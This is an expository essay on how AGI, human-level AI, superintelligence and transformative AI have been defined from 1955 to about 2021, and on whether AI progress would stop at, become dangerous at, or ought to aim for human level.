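# Must AI Reach Human-Level General Intelligence? AGI as Endpoint, Danger Line and Goal in the AI Safety Debate

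## What human-level general intelligence means, and three claims made about it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most or all of the cognitive tasks people can do. Writers disagree about which tasks count, how well a machine must do them, and which people to compare it with. The phrase first appeared in 1997 and became common among computer scientists in the 2000s, though the goal is about as old as AI research. OpenAI and Google DeepMind say their purpose is to develop AGI. Others think it could end human civilization, and some think the idea is confused.

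Much writing on AI risk conflates three beliefs about AGI: that AI is heading towards it, that serious danger begins with it, and that researchers should try to build it. Separating them requires defining some terms.

### Breadth and depth

Narrow AI does one task or a small family of tasks. A chess program plays chess, and translation would require building or training a different system. General-purpose AI handles many tasks, including some its developers never trained it for, and can learn new ones in use. The familiar example is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Some people call language models narrow because all they do is predict text. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) argues that this is misleading, because predicting text well takes so many different abilities that learning to do it produces a fairly general system.

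Generality is the breadth of tasks a system can handle or learn. It is distinct from performance, which is how well the system does them. A pocket calculator multiplies faster and more reliably than any person but does almost nothing else. The first version of ChatGPT could attempt an essay, a recipe, a computer program or a proof, but its proofs were often wrong.

At Google DeepMind, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a paper better known as "Levels of AGI", turned the distinction into a grid. Its two columns are narrow and general. Its rows grade performance:

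- emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better
- competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- expert: at least the 90th percentile
- exceptional: at least the 99th percentile
- superhuman: better than everyone

AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, goes in the superhuman row of the narrow column. ChatGPT, as it stood in September 2023, goes in the general column but only in the emerging row. (Calculator software has a row of its own, "No AI", which reflects a view about what counts as AI and has nothing to do with how well calculators calculate.)

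The percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so a machine's written English is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. The overall grade is the minimum level a system reaches on most tasks, and it can perform well above that level on some of them. Morris and colleagues judged that the language models of 2023 were competent at short essays and simple coding but still at the emerging level in mathematics and factual accuracy. This unevenness makes it hard to say when a machine has reached a given level.

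The grid also has only two columns, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that this makes generality all or nothing, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they graded generality in five steps and kept the top one for a system that can do the entire range of human cognitive tasks.

Definitions of AGI differ on whether it requires autonomy, the ability to act without a person directing each step. Aguirre includes autonomy, describing AGI as the overlap of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Morris and colleagues leave it out because people might build an AGI and then choose to use it as a tool under close control. A machine that could answer any question at expert level but could not run a project by itself might therefore count as AGI for them but not for Aguirre.

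### Human level, but which humans?

Human-level AI means AI that performs as well as people do, whether or not it works the same way. The term is not quite a synonym for AGI. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) point out in *Unsocial Intelligence* that the philosopher Nick Bostrom denies that a machine needs "general" intelligence to reach human level. He judges a machine by whether its results match people's, whatever mix of abilities it uses.

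Aguirre sees two problems with the phrase. People differ enormously in any kind of mental work, so there is no single human level to reach. Intelligence also has many dimensions, so even if someone set a human level for each, a machine would far exceed some and fall well short of others. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further and calls "human-level" a sociological comparison that cannot serve as a definition. Most authors deal with the difficulty by choosing a specific standard, but the standard varies from author to author.

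Some definitions of AGI compare the machine with one ordinary person. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel, who popularized the term, meant a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, requires the machine to match the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult". An older term, high-level machine intelligence, began with a similar comparison. In Walsh's survey of experts and the public, *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), it meant a machine that is no worse than a typical person at most professions. Nobody practises most professions, so such a machine would have a wider range than any typical human.

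Others compare AGI with experts. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Michael Bhaskar defined AGI in 2023 as the point where an AI performs all human cognitive skills "better than the smartest humans", as quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). Aguirre reserves "full" AGI for a system at or above top expert level in essentially every cognitive task. He says no human has this kind of intelligence, though a large group of the best experts would if someone could combine them. He lists average human performance across many tasks as a "weak" sense of the term.

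A third yardstick is the workforce. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023, uses a similar but stricter standard. It defines high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines that can do *every* task better and more cheaply than human workers. A machine that equalled every professional but cost ten times their wages would meet Walsh's definition but not this one.

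Grace and colleagues also asked some of the researchers about the "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so one would expect the two dates to be close. But the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do this for every task by 2047 and for every occupation by 2116. These forecasts are old by the standards of this field, and Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap of about seventy years. Framing may be part of the cause. The people asked about occupations had first thought about particular ones, such as surgeon and truck driver, and only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Whatever the cause, the gap shows that a forecast of "human-level AI" is hard to interpret without knowing the exact question.

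Superintelligence is the least disputed of these terms, though its definitions also vary. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill. This excludes companies and the scientific community. They do things no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they are worse than one person at many things (nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community"). Aguirre's definition is stricter and requires outperforming collective human expertise. Morris and colleagues require outperforming every individual human on a wide range of tasks, which is not far above what Aguirre calls full AGI. So two people who disagree about whether AGI is dangerous, or near, may be picturing quite different machines.

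### The endpoint, threshold and goal claims

Morris and colleagues observe that the concept of AGI "maps onto goals for, predictions about, and risks of AI". Each gives rise to a claim that people can argue about.

The *endpoint claim* is the prediction that AI development leads to human-level general intelligence. A stronger version adds that development stops there, or at least pauses. Bostrom, Aguirre and OpenAI reject the stronger version. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI describes the first AGI as "just a point along the continuum of intelligence" and expects progress to continue past it.

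The *threshold claim* is that catastrophic risk from AI begins only at human-level general intelligence. Someone who accepts it can grant that weaker systems put people out of work or spread falsehoods, but denies that they could cause a civilization-scale disaster.

The *goal claim* is that AI research should aim at human-level general intelligence. Forecasts can't settle it because it concerns what people ought to do, and a person can expect such AI to arrive while wishing it wouldn't.

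Aguirre expects AGI within years if companies stay on their present course, and he wants governments to prevent it with hard caps on the computation used to train and run AI. Companies would instead build powerful tools under human control. He comes close to accepting the threshold claim, because he thinks that societies can govern the risks from such tools but that autonomous, general, superhuman systems threaten human control itself. A safety researcher could share his forecast and his opposition to AGI but accept only the endpoint claim, rejecting the threshold claim because she thinks a narrow system for designing pathogens could kill millions of people long before anyone builds an AGI.

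Someone could also accept only the threshold claim. An engineer might think that only a machine at least as capable as people across the board could bring down civilization, doubt that development is leading to one, and prefer to spend the money on better medical imaging. The goal claim can stand alone as well. A cognitive scientist might want to build a general mind to learn about our own, suspect that commercial AI is drifting towards specialized products, and worry that some army will give a much weaker system the authority to launch missiles.

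Critics of AGI as a goal often think that present systems do serious harm. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, dismissed talk of "powerful digital minds" as hype and called the harms of existing systems "real and present". They listed the exploitation of workers, mass data theft, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They reject putting a hypothetical catastrophe ahead of harm people are already suffering. Their account of present harms is consistent with the threshold claim, which allows for any amount of harm short of catastrophe.

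OpenAI combines the claims differently again, accepting the goal claim and the weaker form of the endpoint claim. It describes danger as rising gradually more than as beginning at a particular threshold. It promised to become more cautious as its systems came closer to AGI, and it placed some of the gravest risks beyond that point, from a misaligned superintelligence or an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence.

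### What each camp wanted from the word

Four groups did most of the arguing in the early 2020s, and they wanted different things from the term.

Existential-risk researchers study threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. They saw AGI, or superintelligence, as a line that people should not cross until they knew how to stay in control. The Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre co-founded, published an open letter in March 2023 asking for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. More than 2,000 people signed it within days.

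Gebru and colleagues wrote their statement in reply to that letter. AI ethics researchers like them study how deployed systems affect the people who build them, use them or are subject to their decisions, and they mostly wanted to set the term "AGI" aside. They argued that talk of artificial minds shifts responsibility to machines when it belongs with the companies that build them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues made a more philosophical objection. They argued that "intelligence" is a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates (as "healthy" does), so every definition of AGI contains a judgement about what is worth doing. OpenAI's definition, for instance, counts economically valuable work and so treats other work as less important. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues wanted such choices made openly so that people outside the industry could contest them.

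The laboratories used AGI first of all to state their mission. Morris and colleagues also wanted it to be a measure, with a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and tracking progress. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that a single language would be best for each of those jobs. According to leaked documents that Aguirre mentions, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion. OpenAI has since used the term less. Altman's *Our principles* (2026) keeps the sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, but uses the abbreviation only once more.

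Sceptics of machine intelligence doubted different things. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, kept the term AGI but wanted a demanding test for it. He said AGI must be flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a human's, and proposed five tasks to check for it, including understanding a novel and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. The test was partly meant to guard against declaring victory early, which happened in 2023, when Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the best language models were already AGIs because generality is the key property and the models had enough of it. Other sceptics, including the computer scientist Yann LeCun, objected to the concept itself because they do not think human intelligence is general. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) takes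 up that objection and adds that AI need not be general to be powerful.

The groups overlap. Legg co-wrote "Levels of AGI". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, another leading AI laboratory, signed a statement that AI poses a risk of human extinction, so they belong to the first group as well as the third. Gebru and Bender are both ethicists and sceptics about machine minds. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who are themselves critical of the idea of AGI, warn other critics that their target is less uniform than they tend to assume.

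## 1955 to 2015: how human-level intelligence became the target, and why it was not expected to be the limit

In August 1955, four researchers proposed bringing ten people together at Dartmouth College, New Hampshire, for two months the next summer. They called their subject "artificial intelligence", which became the field's name. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) started from the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. The researchers wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans" and improve themselves. They thought computers might be too slow and have too little memory for some of this, but that the bigger obstacle was that nobody knew how to write the programs.

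Blili-Hamelin and colleagues trace the field's pursuit of human-level intelligence back at least to the 1955 Dartmouth proposal. The proposal takes its list of problems from the human mind, but it sets no standard of performance. People who hope to build a self-improving machine also have little reason to expect it to stop improving at human level.

### What the target was for

In 1951, Alan Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" before long and eventually to take control, as Muehlhauser (2012) records in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, made superhuman ability the target. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities,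 so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion.

Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he thought one would probably arrive within the twentieth century. He wrote that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Quotations often drop this condition, though Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* includes it. A machine could also start the intelligence explosion without meeting Good's full definition of ultraintelligence. One that was superb at designing machines but could not write a sonnet would be enough, so his argument does not depend on a machine first matching people at everything.

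Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin adopted the term "AGI" around 2002 as the title for a book they were editing about AI with broad abilities "at the human level and beyond". They had been using "Real AI". In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, Goertzel explained that he found this title too edgy because narrow AI is real too. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel thought it lacked pizazz but could find nothing better.

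Goertzel also explains in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* why they passed over "strong AI", the inventor Ray Kurzweil's term. Its opposite, "weak AI", seemed a needlessly insulting label for a chess program as good as Deep Blue, and philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds. He learned only later that Mark Gubrud had used "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on future technology and its dangers, to mean systems that rival or surpass the human brain.

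Goertzel and Pennachin wanted the term AGI to mark out a field. In describing the book, they wrote that AGI work differed from "run-of-the-mill" AI research because its authors were explicitly trying to engineer general intelligence in the short term. The term helped researchers who shared that aim find each other. It did not need to include a criterion for success, and Goertzel concedes that no real intelligence is ever totally general.

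Nils Nilsson, one of AI's early leaders, wanted a way to tell when the field had succeeded. In 2005 he suggested replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with an "employment test". To pass, programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. In a passage quoted in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, he measured progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. His lecture slides list sample jobs including receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer and housekeeping cleaner. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) considered this test more demanding than Goertzel's, which a robot would pass by enrolling at a university and earning a degree as human students do.

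Nilsson's test usefully gives partial marks, but the score cannot go above 100%, and the word "acceptably" means that it doesn't measure how far a program exceeds an acceptable standard. A program that did the accounts a thousand times faster than any accountant would earn the same mark as one that only just kept up. Human level is the top of the scale because of how the test is scored, so the scale is not evidence about the limits of machines.

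### Why expect machines to reach human level at all?

The oldest argument that machines could reach human-level intelligence is that the brain is a physical object. Physics therefore allows an object to do everything people can do with their minds, and an engineer might copy the principle if not the material. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, noted that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years involved creatures in human form. He concluded that the hard part was probably to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Building one with the latent intelligence of a baby would then cost many times more, but the problem would be mostly one of expense.

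This argument gives good reason to think human-level machines are possible, but it doesn't help much in predicting when they will exist. Good counted about ten billion neurons in the cerebral cortex, compared them with electronic components that he expected to run a million times faster, and guessed that such machines would arrive in 1978.

Economic demand gives people a reason to keep trying. People will buy a machine that can do one of the occupations on Nilsson's list for less than the wage, long before any machine can do them all. Good thought the enterprise would be "cheap at the price". AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014) notes that employers will want a machine that costs no more than a person, though a far more expensive one might still be dangerous. (AI Impacts is a research project on the future of AI, founded by Katja Grace, who also led the 2023 survey of AI researchers.) But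 demand shows only that people will try, and customers may want a collection of specialized services, an idea that later writers on transformative AI developed.

The third argument extrapolates from past progress to conclude that if machines keep taking over tasks, they will eventually take over all of them. Bostrom opened his 2014 book *Superintelligence* with a survey of that progress, which Grace (2014) summarized in *Superintelligence Reading Group*. By then AI was very good at board games and was used in hearing aids, route-finders, translation and medical decisions.

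The weakness is that the tasks machines have mastered are not a random sample. Bostrom himself noted that tasks people find intellectually demanding, such as chess, had turned out to be easy for machines, while tasks people do without effort, such as recognizing an object, had turned out to be hard. He also pointed out that researchers had been predicting human-level AI since the 1940s, often too optimistically. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) quotes him as giving human-level machine intelligence "a fairly sizeable chance" by the middle of the century, with some chance that it comes much sooner or much later.

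### Would progress pause there?

There are two reasons to think human level might be the limit. The first is that a program that learns by imitating people has only human performance to learn from. If it learns chess by predicting the moves of club players, one would expect it to play like a club player. There are many records of ordinary people's thinking, few of brilliant thinking, and none of thinking better than anyone's. People made this argument much more often after language models had learned from internet text, but it applies to any program that learns by imitation.

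A machine that learns from people need not be limited to human ability, for two reasons. First, it can combine what many people know. Club players make different mistakes, so a program that learned what their games have in common could play better than any one of them, and a program that had read everything would know more than any person. Second, it can also learn from results. A game has a winner, and software either runs or crashes, so a program can try things and keep what works, whether or not a person ever thought of it.

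The second reason is that whatever limits human intelligence might limit machines too. Good suggested in a 1962 footnote that a brain with more than a certain number of neurons, real or artificial, might run into insuperable problems of organization and become "mentally unbalanced", much as businesses and countries can grow too large. That would explain why people are not much cleverer than they are. But he preferred explanations that would not apply to machines, namely that neurons may already be as small as they can be without too much noise, and that a larger head would make people top-heavy.

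Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, made a similar suggestion half a century later. In an interview that Brundage quotes, he said AI research could one day hit "a kind of wall" of exponentially growing complexity. Human intelligence might face the same wall, which could explain why whales and elephants, whose brains are bigger than ours, are not superintelligent. Computers would then end up as smart as people, but with quicker access to more knowledge. Bengio presented this as a guess. For the wall to be at human level, brains would have to have reached a mathematical limit before the width of the birth canal or the supply of food stopped their growth, which would be a coincidence.

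Good also considered a lower ceiling. Machines might turn out to be merely "fantastically useful", able to translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though most of it would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted people. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed.

Bostrom's case that AI would not pause at human level rests largely on the advantages of being digital. *Superintelligence 5* (Grace, 2014) summarizes the chapter that lists them. Electronic components are about ten million times faster than neurons and exchange signals about two million times faster. They do not have to fit inside a skull, so a machine can have as many as its owner can house. Better memory also looks feasible. People can copy software, and they can edit it easily without destroying the original.

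If AI progress paused at human level, copying alone would make the pause hard to notice. Suppose a company has one program as good as a competent engineer. The company can run a thousand copies as soon as it has the hardware, and each copy starts with everything the first one learned. Hiring and training a thousand engineers takes years. The quality of the work might stay at human level while the quantity went far beyond what a human workforce could produce.

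More copies help with some tasks more than others. Grace's notes on the chapter give the example of looking for a fact on the internet. Someone who thought ten times faster would find it ten times sooner, but ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one. Fast components also don't guarantee fast thought. AI Impacts allowed that an early human-level system might be much slower than a person, as well as more expensive.

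Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, used a diagram to argue against the idea that AI would pause at human level. In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), he wrote that people usually picture intelligence as a line from the "village idiot" to Einstein. He drew a longer line, with a mouse near the left end, then a chimpanzee, then the village idiot with Einstein right beside him, and more line continuing to the right. Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts in the same arrangement, and a chimpanzee could not tell which of them was the genius. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006, he said Einstein should be "way off on the right", which left Yudkowsky speechless.

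Bostrom adopted the picture and wrote that the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence is probably larger than the gap between Einstein and the village idiot. He also compared AI progress to a train that may not even slow down at Humanville Station. Good had similarly argued that once engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, "a further small percentage increase in cost" would let them build the baby Newton and better.

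The picture gives a reason to think that intelligence can go far beyond the human level, because nothing about the human brain suggests that it is the best possible design. It gives much weaker support for another conclusion many readers drew, that a machine would cross the human range in very little time. Human brains are similar in design, but even a small difference between them could take a lot of research to reproduce in a machine if nobody yet knows how. Later critics also rejected the picture's placement of every mind on a single line.

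Bostrom used a formula to reason about how fast an AI system's intelligence would grow. The growth rate equals the effort applied to improving the system ("optimization power") divided by the difficulty of improving it further ("recalcitrance"). He called the point at which the system starts contributing more of the effort than its developers the crossover. After that, if effort grows in proportion to the system's intelligence and difficulty stays constant, growth is exponential. If difficulty also rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear. If difficulty rises faster than that, growth slows, even though the system contributes most of the effort. Bostrom took fast and moderate takeoffs seriously, but he did not rule out a slow one.

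Brundage reports two doubts about the fast versions. The economist Robin Hanson thought "intelligence" was just a name for many good mental modules, so it could not be improved in one place and no single project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. Grace had found surprisingly little historical evidence of a strong relationship between spending on a technology and how fast it then improved.

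A reader in Grace's online discussion group on the book asked why engineers couldn't make the train stop at Humanville by fixing the machine's program permanently in its chips, giving it no radio, and keeping its replacement batteries locked up. That may or may not work, but people would have to choose and enforce such a stop. The proposal therefore doesn't support the stronger endpoint claim that development halts at human level by itself.

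### A machine that matches people at everything

Grace had two replies to the way people talked about human level. The first, which she wrote in 2014, was that if "human-level" means at least as good as a person at every mental skill, then the first such machine will in practice be much better than a person at many of them, and may seem "very super-human".

To see why, suppose a machine has three skills, each scored so that 1 is human level. In this invented example, it starts at 0.5 in translation, 0.2 in programming and 0.01 in managing a building site, and each score doubles every year.

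| Years from the start | Translation | Programming | Site management |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.6 | 0.08 |
| 6.6 | 50 | 20 | 1 |

The weakest skill has to grow a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 doublings. The other skills also grow a hundredfold in that time, so when the machine qualifies as human-level, it is at 50 in translation and 20 in programming. Faster progress would not change those figures, because when all skills grow at the same rate, the final gaps depend only on how uneven the skills were at the start.

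The example's first assumption is that every skill can be measured on a ratio scale, where 50 means fifty times as much as 1. This works for speed and cost, since a machine can translate fifty times as many pages in an hour. It does not work for quality, because nobody knows what a translation fifty times better than a good one would look like. Even chess ratings, which measure skill unusually well, only let us compare differences, so a player rated 2,800 is not twice as good as one rated 1,400.

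The result also depends on equal growth rates. If site management doubled every six months while the other skills still took a year to double, the machine would qualify after 3.3 years, with the other skills at only 5 and 2. Some skills also have an upper limit. Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* gives the example of noughts and crosses, which people can play perfectly after a little practice, so no machine can beat them however much it improves.

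Finally, the example assumes that the three skills grow independently, which may not hold. Luke Muehlhauser, in a report for the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, thought AI would seem to "woosh" past milestones that require human level at every skill, unless the skills most useful for improving AI arrived last. In the example, programming is well past human level by year three. If that helped to build better AI, the last skill would reach human level sooner than the table shows.

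Much of Grace's point holds without any ratios. Unless all the skills reach human level at the same moment, the early ones will have had time to go further when the last one gets there. But the point does depend on skills continuing to improve after they reach human level. If the data argument or Bengio's wall were right, each skill might stop there, and the result would be a machine with a human balance of abilities.

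Grace considered a looser definition, under which a human-level machine only has to be competitive with a person and can have some superhuman talents while lacking some human skills. She set it aside because it was hard to make meaningful. Companies already pay more for some machines than for an employee, so a microscope could count as superhuman in this sense. But she warned that predictions about human-level AI "may apply before the entity is technically 'human-level'". Her warning is a problem for the threshold claim. If the machine in the example could do something dangerous with translation and programming alone, it would be dangerous years before anyone could certify it as human-level.

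Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment, advised against using the term at all, partly because discussions kept getting sidetracked when someone pointed out that AIs won't have a humanlike balance of abilities. Its page adds that a machine might have general intelligence below any human's level, a combination that no known animal has.

### How long machines took to cross the human range

Grace's second reply, *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (January 2015), challenged the idea of a quick crossing. If the village idiot and Einstein are close together in intelligence, a machine should pass from one to the other almost at once. But chess programs took about four decades to go from beating beginners to beating the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Backgammon took about two decades, poker looked similar, and Go programs were still improving. Machine translation and automatic driving were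 harder to measure but also seemed gradual. The clear cases of a crossing in years rather than decades were easy or narrow problems, such as arithmetic.

In 2020 AI Impacts measured several domains again, more carefully. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* measures the human range from a beginner's rating of about 800 to 2,882, the highest rating any human has had. Grace did the same for Go. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* uses a test that gives a program five guesses at what is in a picture, and its human range runs from an untrained person to a trained one.

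| Domain | Years to reach the bottom of the human range | Years to cross it | Years of progress beyond it, to 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 0 | about 49 | about 11 |
| Go | under 19 | over 30 | over 3 |
| ImageNet pictures | over 14 | 3 | 5 |

In the computer game StarCraft, AI Impacts (2020) found, programs needed about twenty years to get from beginner to high professional level.

These durations depend on the level of human skill at which one starts counting. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) reports that Go programs took twenty years to go from losing to children, even with a heavy handicap in the program's favour, to beating everyone in the world. But they went from never having won a game against a professional to being overwhelming world champion in six months, so their progress would have looked sudden to someone who watched only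 professional matches.

Grace was careful about how far all this carried over to general AI. Combining many narrow skills, each crossing its own human range slowly and at a different time, would probably not produce a sudden jump in overall performance. But chess programs may have been a bad model for a mind. They improved by only 30 to 60 rating points each time the hardware doubled. To compare this with brains, she made a deliberately rough calculation:

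- Brain size varies among people by about 10% (one standard deviation), so doubling it is a change of about seven standard deviations on a logarithmic scale.
- Brain size has a correlation of about one third with intelligence, which suggests a gain of about two standard deviations of intelligence.
- One standard deviation of chess performance is about 300 points. If intelligence accounts for half of the variation in chess, the gain is about 300 points.

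A player with a 300-point advantage scores about 85% against the weaker player. So brains might gain five to ten times as much from a doubling as chess programs did, and an AI that worked more like a brain might cross the range much faster. The calculation extends a weak correlation among normal brains to a brain twice the normal size, and Grace called each step problematic. But it does show that slow progress in chess is not enough to conclude that AI in general would cross the range slowly.

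Games give clearer evidence on whether machines pause at human level. In May 2017 the Go program AlphaGo beat the top-ranked human player. By October a new version could beat the May version in 89 games out of 100, a gain of about 360 rating points in five months. The new version had learned only by playing against itself, so it was not limited by human data. In chess, by Arbital's dates, programs were as good as exceptional human players just before 1996 and always won by 2006. By about 2016 even a strong human adviser could no longer improve the machine's play. Image recognition kept improving too, although any program's progress will eventually appear to stall on a test with a maximum score of 100%.

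The language models that followed are a harder test, because they do learn mostly from human writing. In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, and AI has since solved research problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve. The length of the software tasks that models could finish grew at least as fast after GPT-4 as before it. There is no sign of a pause at human level in either field. But in both fields a machine can often check its own answer, by verifying a proof or running the program, so this progress is weak evidence about skills like literary judgement or political advice, where the data argument is stronger.

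Yudkowsky conceded in 2025 that he had underestimated how long machines would take to get from apparent village idiot to apparent Einstein. He added that the crossing had so far taken less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. That is much slower than the weeks or months that many people in his circle once had in mind, but much faster than the comparable progress in chess. The start of the crossing is also hard to date, because the models of those years were worse than almost any adult at some things and already better than Einstein at others.

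## 2016 to 2021: defining advanced AI by its effects and services

It is hard to say whether a machine with very uneven skills has reached human level, and for some purposes it doesn't matter much. A charity deciding whether to spend money on AI risk needs to know how much AI could change the world, and a machine could change it a great deal without resembling a person. Holden Karnofsky took this view in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), when he was about to make AI risk a major priority at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. He explained that the grantmaker was concerned with "transformative AI".

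### Transformative AI

Karnofsky gave a rough definition and a detailed one. Roughly, transformative AI is AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The detailed definition covers any AI that meets one or more of these conditions:

- It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, to develop a technology that becomes the main driver of such a transition.
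- It can do, unaided and for about what people would cost, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of the world's wages.
- It is itself the main driver of the transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

Karnofsky thought that anything meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the rough one, but acknowledged that neither implies the other. If governments banned an AI that could do most jobs, it would meet the detailed definition without transforming anything. An AI that could not work alone but helped scientists so much that they transformed the economy in a decade would meet the rough definition, but might fail all three conditions of the detailed one.

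His examples lack many human abilities, and none would need to be able to run a business or comfort a patient. One is a system that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments to test them, speeding up research as much as the Scientific Revolution did. Another speeds up only a few highly important areas of science. A third makes surveillance far more powerful by interpreting the data, though he said whether this counted would depend on how it played out.

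He intended the term to be less restrictive than "superintelligence", "AGI" or "high-level machine intelligence". Any of those would probably be transformative, but a transformative system need not be any of them. This affects forecasts, because an event that can happen in more ways is at least as likely to happen by a given date. Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance within twenty years, and said it mattered to his view that many of the paths would not require copying most of what a human brain does. He put little weight on surveys of experts, who he suspected were answering off the cuff. He relied more on long technical discussions with three young researchers who were also his friends: Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. (Amodei and Olah later co-founded Anthropic.)

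People remain the standard in two of the three conditions, which an AI meets by replacing scientists or by doing jobs at a competitive price. But the AI no longer has to match people at everything, and the abilities that count are those with large consequences.

### How large a change?

In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser wrote that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it. They had heard consultants and politicians talk about a "fourth industrial revolution" and assumed that Open Philanthropy meant a change of that size. To show the intended scale, he charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. On these measures, the change after the original industrial revolution was much larger than the effect of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

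Researchers were also using "transformative AI" for changes of very different sizes. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) compared four definitions. Two used the industrial revolution as a benchmark. Another, by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, covered AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", but did not specify how large a change counts as radical. Other writers used "transformative" even more loosely, for effects that AI was already having on business.

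Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone proposed splitting the term in two. *Transformative AI* would mean AI that changes society about as much as electricity, the internal combustion engine or nuclear power did. *Radically transformative AI* would mean AI that causes change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, which is roughly what Karnofsky had called transformative. They made irreversibility central to both definitions. Nuclear weapons meet this condition because people cannot forget how to make them, so war between great powers changed permanently after 1945.

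They then described the size of a change along three dimensions:

- generality: how many areas of life it affects
- fundamentality: how far it alters the basic ways in which people live, work and organize
- extremity: how large it is over a short time

Nuclear weapons changed war suddenly and fundamentally, but they affected fewer areas of life than electricity did. The agricultural and industrial revolutions score very highly on all three dimensions.

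"Generality" here describes the effects, which can be broad even if the machine is narrow. The steam engine only turns heat into motion, but it changed mining, manufacturing, travel and where people lived. Swarms of military drones might be transformative in one domain. So a narrow AI could be transformative, or even radically transformative, while a fairly general one might not be transformative at all.

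One problem with defining AI by its effects is that nobody can observe them in advance. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone themselves say that whether surveillance technology transforms a society depends more on politics than on the technology. A developer deciding whether to release a model cannot tell by examining it whether it will be transformative. Karnofsky's first two conditions avoid much of this problem because they concern what a system can do, but they bring back the comparison with people.

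Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found one possible source of warning: radically transformative AI may follow a period of merely transformative AI. People domesticated plants before the agricultural revolution transformed society, and they had steam power before the industrial revolution transformed it again. The pattern comes from only two cases, and both unfolded far more slowly than AI has.

### Automating science

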